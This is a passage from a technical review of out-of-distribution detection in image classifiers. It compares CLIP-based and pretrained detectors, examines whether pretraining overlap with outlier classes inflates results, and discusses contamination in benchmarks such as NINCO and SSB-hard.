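Changing the phrase lowers AUROC by almost three points, which is most of the 3.4-point lead over MCM. The researchers compared phrases on the same four outlier sets as in their main results, so some of that lead may come from fitting the phrase to the benchmark. The Wikipedia titles did worse than MCM, which uses no extra words.

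NegLabel may also help less with near outliers because it favors words far from the known classes. If those classes include leopards and tigers, it may well discard "cat", even though a near-OOD detector needs that word. Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel on a full-size imitation of CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as outliers. It raised the AUROC from 87.2% to 90.2% and cut the FPR95 from 60% to 40%, so the detector still accepted two in five outliers.

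*NegAS* (2026) uses the same idea to detect unknown objects within a scene, with a language model generating the candidate words.

### Collecting outliers along the way

A detector can also gather its own examples while it runs. In *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it stores the features of the most suspicious pictures seen so far. A new picture gets a high score if it resembles the ID training pictures and a low score if it resembles the stored ones. The researchers tried starting the store with real outliers, unrelated outliers, unconvincing crops of ID pictures, or nothing. The choice made little difference overall, though scores were less stable at first when the store started empty.

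Storing suspected outliers works much better for far outliers than for near ones. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the store raised the average AUROC from 82.4% to 93.6% for far outliers, but only from 80.2% to 82.1% for near outliers. This is probably because the detector can only store images that it already scores as likely outliers. Near outliers often get lower outlier scores than unusual ID pictures, so the store fills up with the wrong examples. When added to NegLabel on ImageNet-1k, the method lowered the FPR95 on all four outlier sets, including from 43.6% to 30.7% on textures.

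### Do the rankings carry over to other data?

Most of these comparisons use CLIP and ImageNet. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (July 2026), De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested whether the best detector on ImageNet is also the best on other datasets. They ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 ID datasets, including bird species, satellite images, sketches and handwritten digits. The table gives the FPR95 of four detectors on six of the datasets. MaxLogit is the highest raw similarity, without softmax. The Mahalanobis score here uses ID pictures without their true labels, so it needs more information than the class names alone.

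| ID dataset | MCM | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 61 | 75 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 65 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 32 | 24 | 0 | 70 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 55.8 | 51.3 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

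Each of the seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. NegLabel was the best of the seven on ImageNet-1k and the worst on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR95 but accepted almost every outlier on ImageNet-1k. The averages leave out one dataset because its pictures also appeared among the outliers.

The ranking of the detectors also depended on the model. The researchers tested CLIP and two newer models of the same kind, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, with five detectors that use only the class names. They grouped the datasets into 13 units, and in seven of these the best detector differed between models. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, for example, MaxLogit was best on CLIP and SigLIP2, but MCM was best on PE-Core.

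De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two properties of a picture's similarities to the class names. The level is how well the picture matches its best-matching class name, and the sharpness is how far that match stands out from the average. Pictures with similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 and of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 have the same sharpness but different levels. MCM gives them the same score, while MaxLogit gives the first a higher score. On bird species, level separates ID pictures from outliers almost perfectly, but MCM doesn't use it. Satellite images don't match any of their class names sharply, so sharpness gives MCM almost no information.

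One paper found that NegLabel chose nearly the same words whatever the ID dataset was, and about 90% of them were also chosen for ImageNet. The paper concludes that WordNet covers the outliers of some datasets better than others. Coverage can't be the whole explanation for CIFAR-100, because WordNet contains ordinary words like "cat" and "airplane". NegLabel's preference for words far from the ID labels may be at least as important.

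Some of the high error rates may overstate how often the detectors were wrong. Many of the datasets shared one pool of outliers, and the researchers did not remove pictures whose class also appeared on the ID list, so a detector could be right to accept some of them. The ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST results come from outlier sets built for those datasets, and they also show reversals. On CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, MCM accepted 89% of the outliers with CLIP, 87% with SigLIP2 and 52% with PE-Core. So even in 2026, the names of the known classes were not enough to separate these two datasets, which the fine-tuned ViT had nearly done in 2021.

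Because of these reversals, a team needs some outliers to test which detector suits a new dataset, though zero-shot methods were supposed to make outliers unnecessary. De la Jara and colleagues propose to avoid the choice by combining three scores. They use 1,000 unlabelled ID pictures to convert a detector's own score, a level score and a sharpness score into percentiles, then keep the lowest. A picture that looks unusual in any one respect therefore gets a low score.

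On five standard tasks, this reduced the average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 56.4% to 29.2% for NegLabel. However, the researchers had developed the method on smaller versions of the same tasks. When they applied it unchanged to MCM on SigLIP2 and PE-Core, the average improved for both models, but five of the ten individual results got worse. On CIFAR-100 with CLIP, the combined MCM detector still accepted 57% of the outliers.

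## Had the pretrained models already seen the unknown classes?

When Fort and colleagues tested their ViT on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, they gave it no examples or names of the outliers. But the network had already trained on 14 million labelled photographs, many of which show cats, ships and frogs, as CIFAR-10 does. The objection is that a high score on classes the network has already seen may be little evidence of how the detector would treat something absent from all its training data.

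The class lists support the first half of this objection. ImageNet-21k covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, either directly or through narrower classes. Even ImageNet-1k covers all but deer. It has airliners, sports cars, dozens of birds, several cats, more than a hundred dog breeds, three kinds of frog, a horse (under the name "sorrel"), container ships and several trucks. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that ImageNet-21k includes every ImageNet-1k class except teddy bear.

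The problem also affects the reverse pair. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) repeats a remark by Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) that the CIFAR-100 classes overlap heavily with ImageNet-21k. These classes were therefore not truly unseen when researchers used them as outliers for CIFAR-10.

### Does it matter what the network saw earlier?

One reply is that a detector should reject whatever lies outside its task. An app that identifies mushrooms should reject a photograph of a cat, and its users don't care whether the network once learned to recognise cats. Real classifiers are also usually pretrained. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, note that lightly adapting a large pretrained network has become the mainstream way to build one. As pretraining datasets include more of the web, more of the outliers a classifier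 receives will resemble something in its pretraining data.

Pretraining also doesn't include information about which classes will later count as outliers. ImageNet-21k contains both leopards and cats, so a detector that accepted every class seen in pretraining would accept both. Only fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 makes the leopard a known class and the cat an outlier.

This reply justifies using pretrained models, but not every conclusion drawn from their scores. Pretraining with labels teaches a network to distinguish cats from leopards, which is exactly the distinction the detector needs later, but the network would have had no such training on a newly discovered species.

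A recent proposal makes this difference explicit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each stage of training. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k is the probability density of the data at stage k and τ_k is a threshold. Their own example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from a language model's pretraining but OOD for its later training on instructions.

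Applied to the classes in image classification, the definition separates cases that a single label of "OOD" would merge:

| Picture and classifier | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard, CIFAR-100 classifier | ID | ID |
| Cat, CIFAR-100 classifier | ID | OOD |
| Newly discovered species, CIFAR-100 classifier | OOD | OOD |
| Tissue slide, classifier of tissue slides | OOD | ID |

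The CIFAR pair tests the case in the second row, while many safety arguments for OOD detection concern the third. The definition is harder to apply to models such as CLIP because outsiders often can't inspect the pretraining data, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper is a position paper about how models should respond to unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't test whether detectors do worse in the third case than in the second.

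### Can familiarity make detection worse?

Miyai and colleagues found that earlier exposure to a class can make it harder to reject, whereas the objection assumes that exposure makes rejection easier. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, froze them, and trained only a new final layer on the ID dataset. Some of the networks had been pretrained with ImageNet's labels, and others without labels, using methods such as DINO.

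The researchers took familiar outliers from ImageNet classes that were not in the ID dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID, their main set of these outliers was a reduced version of ImageNet-30 with 13 classes, including toasters, strawberries and hourglasses. The pictures came from ImageNet's validation data and an expanded test set, so the networks had learned the classes but had not trained on those pictures. The table shows the results with CIFAR-100 as ID and MSP as the score.

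| Network | Pretraining | ID accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.77 | 73.88 | 79.98 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL, no labels | 76.54 | 72.87 | 72.50 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV, no labels | 76.33 | 73.28 | 71.67 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2, no labels | 71.91 | 69.22 | 49.23 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.73 | 75.68 | 89.54 |
| ViT-S | iBOT, no labels | 78.45 | 74.42 | 55.51 |
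| ViT-S | DINO, no labels | 76.49 | 73.29 | 56.62 |

On ImageNet-30, the ViT pretrained with labels reached 89.54%, while the DINO network reached 56.62%, not far above chance. Classification accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because iBOT produced the most accurate classifier but one of the worst detectors.

Changing the scoring rule usually didn't help. For the MoCo v2 network, the energy score had an AUROC of 34.9%. A rule based on gradients had 17.2%, which means it ranked the outlier as more normal in about 83 of 100 pairs. DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the final layer, raised SwAV to 96.7% but MoCo v2 only to 63.7%.

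The CIFAR-10 column is more relevant to the original objection. The ViT-S pretrained with labels had learned nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or their subclasses, but its AUROC was only 75.7%. An ordinary ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100 reached 77.1% with the same scoring rule. Earlier exposure to the outlier classes, even with labels, is therefore not enough to produce the 2021 result.

Miyai and colleagues would not call this a test of familiar outliers, because they consider CIFAR images too low in resolution to be familiar to ImageNet networks. But when they trained a final layer on CIFAR-10 instead, the same frozen ViT-S classified 92.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the network clearly had useful information about those classes despite the low resolution. A better reason for caution is that this ViT was small and frozen, whereas Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a larger one.

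### Clustered and scattered outliers

Miyai and colleagues explain their results by linear separability, which is how easily flat boundaries in the network's feature space can separate the outlier classes from other classes. Pretraining with labels gives similar features to all pictures of an outlier class such as toasters. When a new final layer later divides the space among the CIFAR classes, the toasters remain together, away from the regions where the layer is confident. Pretraining without labels doesn't force pictures of the same class together, so the toasters are more scattered and some end up in regions that the layer assigns to a known class.

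Suppose the final layer separates cats from dogs using one feature, and the gap between the two logits equals the value of that feature. Typical dogs lie at 3 and typical cats at −3, so both get a top probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. If five toasters all lie close to 0.5, they get about 0.62, and the detector can reject them. If they lie at −4, −2, 0.5, 2 and 4 instead, the toasters at −4 and 4 get 0.98, so the detector scores them as more normal than a typical cat or dog.

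Clustering alone is not enough, though. If all five toasters lay close to 4, the detector would accept them all. Labels probably help because they also push different classes apart, which makes the toasters less likely to land among the dogs.

This explanation fits the main results, but Miyai and colleagues illustrate the two feature spaces with a diagram instead of measuring how scattered the outliers are. A further test also complicates the explanation. When they replaced the single final layer with a three-layer network, the advantage of pretraining with labels over SwAV on CIFAR-100 versus ImageNet-30 almost disappeared (72.2% against 72.0%). MoCo v2 still did no better than chance.

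CLIP had the same weakness. With CIFAR-100 as ID, a final layer trained on a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 was slightly more accurate than one trained on a ViT of the same size pretrained with ImageNet labels. But CLIP's AUROC on ImageNet-30 was only 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for the label-trained ViT. OpenCLIP, a version trained on about 2 billion captioned images, reached 73.5%. CLIP also did worse on SUN, a dataset of scene photographs, with an AUROC of 61.1% compared with 81.9%.

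Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the variety of pictures CLIP was trained on. They assume that most ordinary photographs resemble something in its 400 million training pictures, but they didn't check the pictures. CLIP also differs from the other network in its training method and use of captions. These results apply to MSP on a trained final layer and don't show how CLIP performs when a detector compares pictures with class names.

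### Fine-tuning removes most of the difference

Fort and colleagues updated the whole network, so the results for frozen networks may not apply to theirs. Miyai and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, with CIFAR-10 as ID and ImageNet-30 as the outliers:

| Network | Pretraining | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 95.77 | 97.09 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2, no labels | 69.39 | 93.04 |
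| ViT-S | Labels | 98.16 | 99.43 |
| ViT-S | DINO, no labels | 80.00 | 99.13 |

The 18-point gap between the two ViTs shrank to 0.3 points. Miyai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the networks lose information they had learned about the outliers. If that information was helping the networks pretrained with labels, losing it should have lowered their scores, but both scores rose. Another possibility is that the tight clusters produced by fine-tuning make outliers less likely to fall inside a known class.

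Outliers from classes seen in pretraining are therefore a danger for frozen networks with a new final layer, but they are unlikely to have hurt the fine-tuned ViT much. The fine-tuning test did not include the harder case, in which CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset.

### Did the detectors respond to sharpness?

As a remedy, Miyai and colleagues ignored the final layer and scored each picture by the distance from its frozen features to those of the k-th nearest ID training picture. Bergman and colleagues had used a very similar rule for anomalies. With either CIFAR dataset as ID and ImageNet pictures as outliers, every network reached at least 99.95%. Even MoCo v2, which had performed at chance with MSP, reached 100%.

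Image sharpness may be a simpler explanation for such a high score. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 pixels wide to 224, so each original pixel filled an area of 49 pixels. The ImageNet pictures were already large and kept much more of their detail. A detector might therefore get a nearly perfect score by separating blurred pictures from sharp ones, without distinguishing the objects in them.

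This is an inference, because Miyai and colleagues did not test the effect of sharpness separately. Some of their other results support it. On CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100, where both sets of images are equally blurred, the nearest-neighbour score ranged from only 77.0% to 83.8% across the four ResNets. The Mahalanobis score on the same frozen features also fell, from 100% on ImageNet-30 to between 72.8% and 76.6% on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100's classes are also closer to CIFAR-10 than toasters are, so the tests differ in more than sharpness.

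Sharpness can't explain all the high scores. The photographs of dishes in Food-101 aren't tiny images that were enlarged, but the nearest-neighbour rule reached at least 99.7% with Food-101 as the ID dataset. With Caltech-101, which contains pictures of objects, the scores ranged from 96.2% to 98.6%. The rule can evidently detect many outliers without a difference in resolution, although a dish of food is easy to distinguish from most ImageNet objects.

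Sharpness may also have contributed to the poor MSP results. With CIFAR-100 as ID, DINO's AUROC was 33 points lower than that of the ViT pretrained with labels, but on Food-101 and Caltech-101 the gap was only 4 or 5 points. MoCo v2 was still 25 points behind on Food-101, so the problem with familiar outliers remained for at least one network.

One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Miyai and colleagues added two sets of photographs, one of species from iNaturalist and one of scenes from SUN. Both sets look like ImageNet's photographs but show none of the ImageNet-1k classes.

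| Pretraining of frozen ResNet-50 | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.77 | 87.31 | 89.85 |
| BYOL, no labels | 86.02 | 83.63 | 88.40 |
| SwAV, no labels | 81.05 | 87.45 | 88.69 |
| MoCo v2, no labels | 69.39 | 73.79 | 78.69 |

The network pretrained with labels did 6 to 8 points better on the familiar classes, while SwAV did 6 to 8 points worse. The outliers in all three sets are ordinary photographs, so the blur of the CIFAR images can't easily explain these opposite results. The labelled network's result supports the objection that labelled exposure makes an outlier easier to reject. However, the sets show different subjects, and some of the difference may be because those subjects are easier or harder for particular networks.

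Researchers could remove the sharpness problem by shrinking the ImageNet-30 pictures to 32 pixels, enlarging them again, and repeating the test. If the nearest-neighbour score stayed close to 100%, sharpness would not explain the high score.

### Does pretraining help more with familiar outliers?

If overlap explains the benefit of pretraining, the benefit should be larger for outlier classes that the pretraining data contain. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested 54 models with ImageNet-1k as ID and outliers from other parts of ImageNet-21k. Among the more accurate models, AUROC jumped while accuracy hardly changed, which they attribute to pretraining on data similar to the outliers. But all those outliers came from ImageNet-21k, so generally better features could have produced the same jump.

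Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) compared 484 ImageNet classifiers in *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* They found that distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved outlier detection more than pretraining on a larger dataset did.

We can learn little from this ranking about the effect of overlap, partly because of how the test works. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) describe the method in a later version, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, which takes its outliers from ImageNet-21k. For each classifier, they measured average confidence on 150 pictures from every eligible outlier class, sorted the classes by this average, and formed 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from easiest to hardest. They then tested the classifier on 50 other pictures from each class.

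The hardest classes can therefore differ between networks, so a comparison may not use the same outliers for each one. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that 38% of the pictures they sampled from this benchmark were not outliers, because they contained an object from an ImageNet-1k class. A classifier should be confident about such pictures, so they are probably concentrated in the groups that count as hardest.

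Bitterwolf and colleagues made a more direct comparison using NINCO, their hand-checked set of 64 outlier classes for ImageNet-1k classifiers. They checked each class against ImageNet-21k, with help from a classifier trained on that dataset. Fifty-five classes overlapped with ImageNet-21k and nine did not. They saw no substantial difference between the two groups in how much pretraining helped.

Their detailed results give a more mixed picture. Seven of their networks come in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and one trained only on ImageNet-1k. Subtracting the FPR95 of the first version from that of the second gives the benefit of pretraining, in percentage points:

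| Network | MSP, 55 overlapping classes | MSP, 9 other classes | Mahalanobis, 55 overlapping classes | Mahalanobis, 9 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 18.3 | 13.5 | 33.8 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| BiT | 12.1 | 4.5 | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| Average of all seven | 13.9 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With MSP, all seven networks gained more on the overlapping classes, which is consistent with the objection. With the Mahalanobis score, six of the seven gained more on the other classes. The exception was the ViT, the kind of network used in the 2021 result, which gained about 9 points more on the overlapping classes. But pretraining also cut the ViT's FPR95 on classes outside ImageNet-21k from 56.6% to 31.7%, so overlap may explain part of the benefit for this network but apparently not all of it.

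Nine classes are too few for a firm conclusion. If a detector accepts 90% of the pictures from one class instead of none, its average acceptance rate across the nine classes rises by 10 points, and NINCO's classes vary that much in difficulty. The two groups also differ in difficulty for networks without large-scale pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise caution for these reasons.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the nine classes are. NINCO takes 35 of its 64 classes from a collection of species chosen for being absent from ImageNet-21k. Yet only nine NINCO classes have no overlap with ImageNet-21k, so at least 26 of those 35 do overlap with it, perhaps because it contains a broader class such as "octopus". A class with no exact match may also have close relatives in the pretraining data.

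Earlier exposure to a class doesn't guarantee its detection, as NINCO's Galápagos fur seals show. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the fur seal pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a pretrained ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, which includes sea lions but not fur seals, the detector accepted 98% of the fur seal pictures as in-distribution. Either fine-tuning had erased the distinction between the two animals or the scoring rule failed to use it.

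### Removing the classes before pretraining

The most direct test of the objection is to remove the outlier classes from the pretraining data. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes before pretraining a network for that dataset. But those were the known classes, so the experiment tested whether pretraining helps when it excludes those classes. It did not test the effect of having seen the outliers.

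Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues (2023), in *OpenPatch*, studied three-dimensional shapes instead of photographs. Their networks process point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. The researchers pretrained a network on about 47,000 shapes from 1,156 classes, then used its frozen features to detect unknown classes in scans of real objects. The examples of known classes were synthetic shapes. They repeated the pretraining after removing every class that was the same as, or related in meaning to, a known or unknown class in the test.

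They compared four scoring rules. OpenPatch divides an object into parts, matches each part to the most similar part of a known object, and scores the object using both the distances and the mix of classes among the matches, since an object with some parts that resemble a chair and others that resemble a sink is probably neither. The extreme value machine (EVM) fits a statistical distribution to each known class. The other two rules are the distance to the nearest known example and the Mahalanobis score.

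| Scoring rule | AUROC, all classes in pretraining | AUROC, related classes removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 57.3 | 62.1 | +4.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 60.6 | 62.8 | +2.2 |
| EVM | 66.1 | 60.9 | −5.2 |
| OpenPatch | 72.0 | 67.1 | −4.9 |

Removing the overlap lowered two of the four scores and raised the other two, and the average hardly changed. If overlap were the main reason pretrained features work, all four should have fallen. Rabino and colleagues attribute most of the drop for OpenPatch to the smaller amount of pretraining data, but they didn't test this explanation by removing the same number of unrelated shapes instead. Because they removed the known classes too, the drop could also come from weaker features for those classes.

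The experiment is still a reason not to assume that overlap always inflates scores, but it can't settle the question for photographs. The pretraining dataset was hundreds of times smaller than ImageNet-21k, the networks were frozen, and the best AUROC was only 72%, so there was much less success for overlap to explain.

### What would settle the question?

To settle the question, researchers could pretrain three ViTs of the same design. The first would use all of ImageNet-21k. The second would use a version without any pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships or trucks. The third would use a version that keeps those pictures but omits an equal number of pictures and classes unrelated to either CIFAR dataset. The researchers would then fine-tune all three identically on CIFAR-100, test them on CIFAR-10 with both MSP and the Mahalanobis score, and repeat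 the whole process several times. Both CIFAR datasets have the same resolution, so differences in sharpness would not affect the results.

The third network is necessary because the second would have less data as well as less overlap. If both reached about 96%, overlap would explain almost none of the 2021 improvement. If the third reached 95% and the second only matched the old record of 85%, overlap would explain nearly all of the improvement. If the second reached 90% instead, overlap would explain about half.

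Choosing which pictures to remove would be the hardest part. Deleting the class "dog" would leave more than a hundred breed classes, and deleting those would still leave dogs in photographs of sofas and gardens, or under broad labels such as "animal". Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected five outlier datasets built by filtering ImageNet-21k by class, and found known objects in 20% to 53% of the pictures. A classifier could flag pictures for removal, but people would have to check a sample to estimate how many it had missed.

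Researchers would also have to decide how unfamiliar the outliers should be. A network that has never seen a house cat may still have learned useful features from lynxes and cheetahs. Removing cats first, then other members of the cat family, and then more distant relatives would show how quickly detection worsens as the outlier becomes less familiar. CIFAR-100's leopards, lions and tigers would have to remain in the fine-tuning data, so even the strictest version would not make a cat as unfamiliar as an animal whose relatives the network had never seen.

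## Do the gains hold on harder tests and outside everyday photographs?

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called the most popular benchmarks saturated, citing the fine-tuned ViT's 96% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. To make harder outliers, they trained a generative network to produce pictures that resemble the ID data but make an ensemble of classifiers disagree. ViTs did consistently worse on these pictures than on the standard pairs. But a generated picture may not show a new class, or even a recognisable object. The main successors to the CIFAR pairs use real photographs and many more known classes.

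### Tests with a thousand known classes

These tests use ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. Its pictures are full-size, and with so many known classes a near outlier can be very near indeed. Three outlier sets matter most:

| Test set | Pictures | Outlier classes | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 1,000 | ImageNet-21k |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 | Species photographs and other collections |
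| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 | 637 | ImageNet-21k, without living things |

SSB-hard is the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced alongside their argument about accuracy. They chose its classes by their distance from ImageNet-1k classes in the WordNet tree. NINCO is a hand-checked set that Bitterwolf and colleagues published in 2023. OpenOOD v1.5, the current version of the standard benchmark suite, uses SSB-hard and NINCO together as its near-OOD test for ImageNet-1k. Its far-OOD test uses plants from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O.

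Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, wanted outliers that differ from ImageNet-1k only in their classes. They started from ImageNet-21k, whose pictures were collected the same way, and removed every ImageNet-1k class along with all broader and narrower classes. They also removed all living things, because WordNet categorizes them inconsistently and, for example, does not list cattle under "herbivore". Then they spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out the viola because it looks like a violin. A final review of the pictures took six hours, which for one reviewer is less than a second per picture, so some mistakes probably remain.

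### Known objects in the outlier sets

A more serious problem with earlier ImageNet-scale tests was that some of their outlier images contained objects from ImageNet-1k classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues counted such images in a random sample of 400 from each of the common outlier sets, leaving out unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Pictures containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
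| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this ID contamination comes from overlapping class lists. For example, Places has the class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has "hay". In other cases the class is new, but the picture also shows an object from an ID class, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

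Contamination can penalise the better of two models. One of the pictures shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet-1k class, but flying fox is not. A ViT recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the picture, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that it rejected the picture, which counted as a success even though the model had recognised nothing in it.

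Even a perfect detector would score badly on such a set. Pictures with a known object make up 41.6% of SSB-hard. The detector would reject every true outlier but, at the usual threshold, accept about 95% of these pictures, so its FPR95 would be about 40%. On Places, its FPR95 would be about 57%.

Real detectors can get a lower, and so better, score than this by wrongly rejecting Places pictures that contain known objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a large ViT called EVA02-L with 21 scoring rules, and its best FPR95 on Places was 25.3%. On a cleaned sample of the same set, no rule brought the FPR95 below 9.2%. If the sample is representative, the network accepted at most about 36% of the Places pictures that contain known objects, compared with 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The difference is probably because the objects are often in the background or partly hidden.

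Cleaning the test sets also changes the gaps between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from their sample of Species, the FPR95 of a ViT fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contamination had therefore understated the Mahalanobis score's advantage by about seven points on each set.

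### New classes or a new style?

A clean test can still mislead if its pictures look different from the ID pictures for reasons unrelated to their classes. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar styles. They divided each set into 100 groups by each picture's distance from its closest match in ImageNet-1k, measured with features from a network trained on a separate collection. At the same distance, several newer scoring rules responded more strongly to a new style than to a new class. In one case, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but greatly raised the picture's outlier score under two of these rules.

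Across nine scoring rules and 13 networks, the newer rules were hardly better than MSP at detecting the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Some of their apparent progress on older benchmarks must therefore have come from something other than recognising new classes. The same concern applies to NINCO, though less strongly. More than half of its classes come from species photographs, which differ from ImageNet's in other ways besides their subjects.

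### Which kind of pretraining helps?

On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k produced the best detectors. A ViT-B pretrained this way and scored with the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average FPR95 of all the combinations they tried, so the approach from 2021 also performed best on a much harder test.

The gain was larger than higher accuracy would predict. With MSP as the score, FPR95 fell fairly steadily as accuracy rose, and pretrained networks did better than others of similar accuracy. When each network used its best scoring rule instead, all the networks trained only on ImageNet-1k performed about equally well, regardless of accuracy, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did clearly better. One of these, a BiT (the kind of ResNet that had trailed the ViT on the CIFAR pair), classified only about 82% of ImageNet pictures correctly but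 detected outliers better than every network without the extra pretraining.

Other kinds of pretraining raised accuracy without the same benefit to outlier detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested four ViTs that started from CLIP's weights and one convolutional network pretrained on Google's JFT dataset of 300 million pictures. All five were among the most accurate classifiers in the study but were surprisingly poor at detecting outliers. CLIP given only the class names, without training on ImageNet, could not compete with ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

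Müller and Hein confirmed the pattern in 2024 with 296 ViTs, including 74 based on CLIP. On the CLIP-based networks, the Mahalanobis score commonly accepted more than 90% of the outliers. The highest logit worked better, but CLIP pretraining often gave at most a slight improvement over training on ImageNet-1k alone. CLIP learned from far more pictures than ImageNet-21k contains, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training, which compares pictures and captions by the angle between their features, arranges those features in a way that doesn't suit distance-based rules.

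This matters for the 2021 result because "large-scale pretraining" covers methods with very different effects. The evidence from NINCO supports pretraining with ImageNet-21k labels much more strongly than pretraining on the largest dataset available.

A good average also hides complete failures. These are the shares of outliers that the best detector in the NINCO study accepted from some of the hardest classes:

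| Outlier class | Accepted | Known class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

Most people would struggle to tell a fur seal from a sea lion, but not a donut from a bagel. Besides the ViT, the researchers examined ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which also had trouble telling donuts from bagels. A detector's average over 64 classes is of little use to people who expect outliers like these.

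### Black, white and grey pictures

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of simple synthetic pictures, such as noise and plain colours, which any good detector should reject. They call these sets "unit tests", after the checks programmers run on their code, and suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the 400 pictures in it. A completely black picture can occur in practice, for example when the lens is covered or the camera is broken.

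The scoring rules that did best on natural outliers often failed the unit tests. The Mahalanobis score, a variant of it, and ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. The table shows the percentage of pictures accepted in three of the tests.

| Network | Pretraining | Scoring rule | Black | White | Grey |
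|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21k | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | None | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | None | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pretraining helped on some of these tests. It cut the share of single-colour pictures that the ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score accepted from 100% to 2.8%. But the pretrained version still accepted every black, white and grey picture, a failure that testing only a few colours would have missed.

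The ViT in the table passed, but Müller and Hein showed that this depends on how it was trained. The important settings were the learning rate during fine-tuning and the weight decay during pretraining, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Networks pretrained with the larger of two penalties and fine-tuned at the lower learning rate did well on both NINCO and the unit tests. Among these, the networks that were most accurate during pretraining tended to detect NINCO's outliers best.

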